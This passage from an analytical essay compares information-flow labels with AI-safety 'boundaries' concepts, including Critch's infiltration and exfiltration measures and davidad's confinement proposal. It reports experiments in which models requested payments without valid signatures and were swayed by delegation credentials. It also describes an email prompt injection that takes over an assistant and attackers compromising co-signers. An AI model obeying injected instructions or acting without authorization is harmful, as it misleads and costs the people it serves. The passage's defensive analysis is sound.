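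To answer the second question, they list the sets of principals whose joint signatures are sufficient. If any two of A, B and C may approve a $100 expense claim, the list is

{A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C}.

This is logically equivalent to the two-of-three formula for releasing jointly owned data, and the list of sets can grow as quickly as the number of clauses in that formula.

Before the payment tool acts, it checks the signatures itself. They must be recent enough and cover the particular claim, the requested action and the current version of the record. This makes the consent narrower than an ordinary declassification, since a signature for one payment expires and can't authorize a different one. But the signatures control only the action, and don't restrict what a recipient does with any information the action sends out.

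The researchers tested what happens when a model requests an action without a valid set of signatures. Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick made such requests in 52.1% and 54.2% of these trials, but the tool blocked every one, so the payments did not depend on whether the models understood the rule.

A claim with valid signatures can still be false. Zhu and colleagues use the term "authority cut" for the size of the smallest set of signers that can approve a claim. Under the two-of-three rule it is two, so an attacker who controls two signers can approve a false expense claim, and the tool will accept it. In one of their experiments, evidence that an authorized party had delegated its authority made Claude Sonnet 5 between 33.3 and 41.7 percentage points more likely to choose the protected action when the claim was false. The increase was similar when the claim was true. The model couldn't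 see whether the claim was true, so the credentials made it more willing to act without helping it tell true claims from false ones.

The authority cut also assumes that the signers' credentials are independent and that honest signers don't approve unsupported claims. Agents could violate both assumptions. If two people keep their agents' signing keys on the same computer, an attacker who takes over that computer can sign for both agents. Even with separate keys, if all three agents run on the same model, one misleading message might persuade two of them to sign.

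## Do owned labels give a template for agents that each control their own boundary?

The agent systems described so far rely on outside software to keep people's information apart. Work on membranes starts from an agent that maintains its own boundary, as a bacterium does. Owned labels are a good guide to whose permission is needed to cross that boundary, but they help much less with finding or defending it.

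### Inside, outside and two kinds of boundary

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch defines a living system as a part of the world with a boundary that approximately separates its inside from everything else. Some features of the boundary carry influence outward and others carry it inward. The boundary and the inside together make decisions that keep this arrangement going.

At any moment, the complete state of the world then has four parts:

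- V, the inside, which Critch calls the viscera.
- A, the active part of the boundary. The inside mostly controls it, so an observer can interpret it as the agent's actions.
- P, the passive part of the boundary. The environment mostly controls it, so an observer can interpret it as the agent's perceptions.
- E, the environment, which is everything else.

Critch calls the boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket". A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two other sets, so that someone who knows the blanket's state learns nothing more about one side by looking at the other. His version is directed because influence leaves through A and enters through P.

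Real boundaries leak, and Critch measures the leaks with conditional mutual information, the quantity I(x; z | y) from the ⊕ example. Write V′, A′, P′ and E′ for the four parts one time step later. Then

infiltration = Agg I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = Agg I(P′, E′; V | A, P, E).

Agg combines the values from all time steps, for instance by taking their average or maximum. Infiltration is how much knowing the environment improves predictions of the agent's next state when the agent's inside, actions and perceptions are already known. Exfiltration is how much knowing the inside adds to predictions of what happens outside.

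Suppose an agent holds a secret bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and nothing outside the agent gives a clue to its value. If a sensor in the next room picks up the bit from the agent's electrical activity, exfiltration at that step is 1 bit. If the agent announces the bit, exfiltration is zero, because the announcement first changes A, and anyone who knows A can then predict what the environment will receive without looking at V.

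The choice of Agg matters for secrets that can leak only once, such as a password. If the sensor picks up the bit at one step out of 1,000 and nothing leaks at the others, the maximum is 1 bit but the average is 0.001 bits.

An agent can also score zero and have no privacy left. If the environment already contains a complete copy of the agent's inside, V adds nothing to E and exfiltration is zero. Lakin makes a related point in a written dialogue, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, saying that the boundary idea stops working for an observer who can scan and simulate somebody's brain.

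Critch also describes the agent by a decision rule, which predicts V′ and A′ from V, A and P. No such rule can be perfectly accurate unless infiltration is zero, because the rule ignores E. He uses this rule to recognize consent. In his two-cell example, each cell's own rule has to keep working and lead the cell to open up.

### A division of a causal model

The four parts do not have to be separate regions of space. Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, quotes examples from Critch that include a person's skin and the firewall around a computer network.

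The AI safety researcher davidad goes further and says that boundaries divide a causal model, not physical space. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* points readers to his explanation, which he gave in a reply about specific boundary violations. The model is a simplified description of what affects what, in which a person and their surroundings influence each other only through the boundary. An act pierces the boundary if it makes this model predict worse than the best model that has the same variables but also lets the person and their surroundings influence each other directly.

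By this test, ordinary speech probably does not pierce a boundary, because hearing is one of the channels in the model, but a noise loud enough to injure someone does. Pouring concrete around an occupied house probably does too, even though the concrete touches nobody, because in the model people can usually walk to a nearby street. Davidad is unsure about advertising, which arrives through the ordinary channels even when it manipulates people, and he considers this a weak point of the concept.

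### Matching the two accounts

The *compilation* itself divides an agent's boundary into what only the agent can observe and what only the agent can control, and likens these to read and write permissions on a computer. Most of the other matches below are inferences from the definitions.

| Membranes | Decentralized labels | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|
| An agent | A principal | Inference |
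| The sole ability to observe something | Permission to read | *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* |
| The sole ability to control something | Permission to write | *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* |
| Outward flow through A | Output under a confidentiality policy | Inference, though Lakin tentatively links exfiltration with privacy |
| Inward flow through P | Input under an integrity policy | Inference |
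| Verifying what comes in and signing what goes out | Evidence of who has influenced the data | Lakin describes the checks, and the match is an inference |
| A decision to let something out | Declassification | Inference |
| A decision to rely on something from outside | Endorsement | Inference |

AI assistants complicate the match between agents and principals. Alice's assistant may have a boundary of its own in Critch's sense, but in the label model it is a program that runs with her authority. If it releases her data by mistake, the label check passes just as it would if Alice had approved the release.

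The table matches policies with flows through A and P, whereas infiltration and exfiltration measure flows that avoid both. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in an email, and Alice's assistant reads and obeys them. The email came in through P, so infiltration is zero even though the attacker now controls the assistant. With an integrity policy, a payment tool that accepts only {Alice: Alice} will refuse the assistant's payment requests if they carry a record that the attacker influenced them.

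On the other hand, a label checker usually misses leaks that Critch's measures would register, such as a secret that someone infers from how long a program takes, so the two ideas cover different failures. Labels regulate what passes through sanctioned channels, and they protect the data only to the extent that the membrane blocks everything else.

Neither boundaries nor labels guarantee that an agent gets what it needs. Davidad thinks that destroying all of someone's food sources would almost surely not pierce that person's boundary, so he would add a few separate goals, such as clean water. Labels have a similar gap, since they don't ensure that a computer does its work.

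### What the label model adds

The strongest reason to borrow from the label model is that the membrane writers still need a good account of consent. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad describes a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumor. An AI system that simply protected everyone's boundaries would stop the operation. He wants "boundary protocols" that allow for such consent, an idea he associates with Critch, but he doesn't yet see how to work out the mathematics.

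An owned integrity policy fills part of the gap. We can treat the patient's body as a variable with the policy {Patient: Patient}, which accepts only changes that the patient alone has influenced. The surgeon's cut fails this check until the patient endorses it. A relative or hospital manager cannot endorse it without the patient's authority, and the patient's consent to one surgeon does not allow another to operate.

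This arrangement needs no central authority to decide which operations are good for people. Each agent's consent is recorded separately, so an outsider can check whose permission is missing, and one agent's permission doesn't bind another. If Alice and Bob share a hospital room and Alice agrees to let a camera film it, Bob's policy on his own image still applies.

It also suits Critch's aim of treating boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, a view that Lakin quotes with approval. A system can enforce labels based only on what an owner has authorized, without information about what the owner wants or why. Authorizations are much easier to establish than a person's whole set of preferences.

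The label model gives the owner of information the power to release it, and Lakin has a practical reason for doing something similar. In a summary of Critch's definition, he writes that avoiding exfiltration would be desirable, but he isn't sure anyone but the person concerned can reasonably prevent it. If he is right, each agent has to guard its own secrets, and an outside protector can do little more than avoid prying. This is plausible for thoughts a person has never expressed, but less so for facts that a relative can disclose, as Tom found with Nora's genome.

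The label model would also leave much unresolved in the surgical example. An endorsement establishes who approved a change but doesn't by itself describe which change the patient had in mind. A workable boundary protocol would need approvals that cover one action and then expire, more like the signatures on an expense claim.

### After the information has left

Suppose Alice's agent tells Bob's agent her new address, and Bob's agent passes it to Carol's. At each step the address leaves through one agent's active boundary and enters through another's passive boundary. Nothing bypasses a membrane, so exfiltration is zero for both Alice and Bob. Alice agreed to the first step but not the second, and her membrane has no effect on the address once it is outside.

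A label would stay attached to the address. If Alice's agent sent the address with the label {Alice: Alice, Bob}, Bob's agent could use it but could not release it to Carol's agent without Alice's authority.

A kind of membrane used in object-capability programming lies between these two. Mark Miller is one of the main developers of this approach to computer security, and the *compilation* includes it because of his work. In an object-capability system, a program can use an object only if it holds a reference to it, and it can't obtain a reference by guessing. A membrane is a wrapper around a group of connected objects.

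For example, Alice's agent might give Bob's agent a wrapped reference to her address book:

1. Bob's agent asks the book for Dana's entry. The membrane wraps the entry too before passing it out, so Bob's agent never holds a direct reference to anything inside.
2. Bob's agent forwards the wrapped entry to Carol's agent. Carol's requests still have to go through Alice's membrane.
3. Alice's agent switches the membrane off. The book and the entry stop responding to both Bob's agent and Carol's.

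This gives Alice more control than she would have if her agent checked only the first request. However, a phone number is plain text, which such membranes normally let through unwrapped. If Bob's agent copied Dana's number before step 3, it still has the copy and can give it to Carol. The membrane controls continued access to Alice's objects, while a label also controls what happens to the copy.

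### Who makes the others comply?

A label can follow data into Bob's computer only if something there enforces it. Alice and Bob therefore need a platform they both trust, as with WebTax. A bacterium, by contrast, builds and repairs its own membrane, which works even if its neighbors don't cooperate.

The importance of this difference depends on what someone wants from membranes. According to the *compilation*, Miller thinks that safety comes from good security rather than from the absence of threats. On that view, agents should become better at defending themselves, and a label does little to protect data that has already reached an unfriendly computer, because that computer can ignore it.

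Davidad's proposal does include an enforcer. He would confine very capable AI systems and take from them only plans for bounded tasks. Each plan would have to satisfy safety criteria that people can verify, including one against violating the natural boundaries of humans. Whoever checks the plans would play much the same role as Jif's compiler, which rejects a program before it runs. Owned labels fit this proposal better than they fit Miller's approach, because a checker could consult a record of each person's consent. But everyone affected would have to trust the checker, which is a much larger demand than asking Bob and Preparer to trust the same compiler.

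### Finding the agents

The label model starts with a list of principals, and new ones can join. Critch's definition, unlike the label model, requires someone to find the agents in the world and work out where one ends and the next begins.

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, illustrated the difficulty with a grasshopper that might jump left or right. If the model's variables are the properties of small regions of space at particular times, no fixed set of regions contains all of the grasshopper and nothing else, whichever way it jumps. Demski later qualified the objection, and davidad's view suggests one way around it, using variables that describe the grasshopper wherever it is. But then somebody has to identify the grasshopper before drawing the boundary.

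Boundaries can also contain one another. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* uses Markov blankets to decide what belongs to a mind, and argues that the mind's boundary is nested and sometimes includes objects in the environment. The standard example, from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, is the notebook that Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, relies on as other people rely on memory.

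Nesting is different from the acts-for relation. A town's boundary may contain Amy, but that doesn't give the town the right to release her medical records or give Amy the right to speak for the town. Someone still has to decide which powers each has over the other, and the acts-for relation can record that decision.

Sometimes people also have to choose the boundary itself. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* points out that the limits of property and communities vary with law and custom, and asks when a fetus or baby gets its own boundary. In such cases, an agreed list of principals may reflect that choice more honestly than a formula that seems to discover them.

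Davidad also objects to a mathematical assumption in Critch's definition, that the whole world moves forward in steps on one clock. He calls this clearly inadequate and would prefer to record only which events can influence which others. That would also suit agents on separate computers, which have no perfectly shared clock.

### A quantity without an owner

Mutual information measures a flow in bits but doesn't identify who may permit it, which is awkward when a leak involves two agents.

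Suppose Alice holds a private random bit a and Bob holds a private random bit b. A faulty device near both of them picks up a ⊕ b without going through either agent's active boundary. In Critch's definition, Alice's environment is everything outside her, including Bob's inside, so it contains b. As in the earlier ⊕ example, this gives Alice an exfiltration of

I(a ⊕ b; a | b) = 1 bit.

Bob's exfiltration is also 1 bit, by the same reasoning. But the device has recorded only one bit in total, and if Alice and Bob count as a single agent, that agent's exfiltration is 1 bit. The same leaked bit counts in full against each of them, so adding the agents' scores would overstate the loss.

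The joint label {Alice: Alice; Bob: Bob} and the measure both show that the leak concerns Alice and Bob. The label also requires both owners to consent to a deliberate release, a rule that the measure can't express. It doesn't record the size of the leak, which the measure gives in bits.

An owner might want to combine the two, for example by allowing no more than 10 bits about a secret to leave through an approved channel. Critch's definition of exfiltration can't measure this because it excludes what leaves through A. The owner would need a separate measure of how much the agent's actions reveal and an estimate of what each recipient already knows.

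The scores also depend on the probabilities someone assigns to possible histories of the world. If Alice's bit is almost certain to be 0, leaking it scores close to zero bits, even if the leak has serious consequences for her when the bit is 1. Two agents that assign different probabilities could therefore disagree about how much has leaked, even if they agree on everything that happened.

### A notebook that two agents share

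Suppose Alice's agent and Bob's agent share a notebook file. Bob's agent copies a random bit from its private memory into the notebook. Alice's agent reads the bit, and Carol's agent would like to see it too. The result depends on where the notebook belongs.

| Where the notebook belongs | What the measures register | Matching confidentiality label | Whose authority can release it to Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
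| Inside Alice's boundary | 1 bit of infiltration for Alice if Bob's agent writes in it directly | {Alice: Alice} | Alice's |
| Inside both boundaries | 1 bit of infiltration for Alice and 1 bit of exfiltration for Bob | {Alice: Alice, Bob; Bob: Alice, Bob} | Alice's and Bob's together |
| Inside a third agent, Keeper | Nothing, if every request goes through Keeper | {Keeper: Alice, Bob} | Keeper's |

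If the notebook is inside Alice's boundary, it is part of her agent's memory, much like Otto's notebook. Bob's agent should send a message and let Alice's agent decide whether to write it down. It also has to ask her agent before reading anything. Once the message is written down, Alice's agent can change it, delete it or show it to Carol, and no membrane detects a violation.

Labels would give Bob more protection here. If his entry has the label {Bob: Alice, Bob}, Alice's agent can read it but cannot store it in a notebook labeled {Alice: Alice}, because nothing in that label covers Bob's policy. Bob would have to remove his policy first, so he would know he was giving up control of the entry.

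If the notebook is inside both boundaries, Critch's measures count normal use of it as infiltration and exfiltration, even though both agents wanted the exchange. When Bob's agent writes the bit, something from Alice's environment changes her inside without passing through P, which counts as infiltration. When Alice's agent copies the bit into its private memory, something from Bob's inside reaches his environment without passing through A, which counts as exfiltration.

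Drawing one boundary around the pair would avoid this, because the exchange would be internal and only Carol would be outside. But Bob's agent could then read all of Alice's private memory without affecting the pair's score. Protecting Alice from Bob would require a second boundary around her agent alone, which would again raise the question of where the notebook belongs.

Labels handle shared use more easily, because two owners can each have a policy on one notebook without defining either owner's boundary. As with the joint tax return, Alice and Bob can choose whether a release needs approval from both of them or only one. Critch's measures provide no basis for choosing between these rules.

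The third option gives the notebook its own boundary and a small program, Keeper, to maintain it. A plain file would not meet Critch's definition, because it makes no decisions and does nothing to preserve itself. Keeper receives requests, checks them against a rule that Alice and Bob have accepted, and sends replies. The rule can be more detailed than a list of readers. For example, it could let each agent delete only its own entries, or require both to approve any reply to Carol.

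With a membrane alone, Keeper can't stop Alice's agent from reading an entry and repeating it to Carol. The label {Keeper: Alice, Bob} can prevent this if Alice's agent runs on a platform that enforces it. Since neither Alice nor Bob acts for Keeper, both depend on whoever wrote the program and runs the computer it is on.
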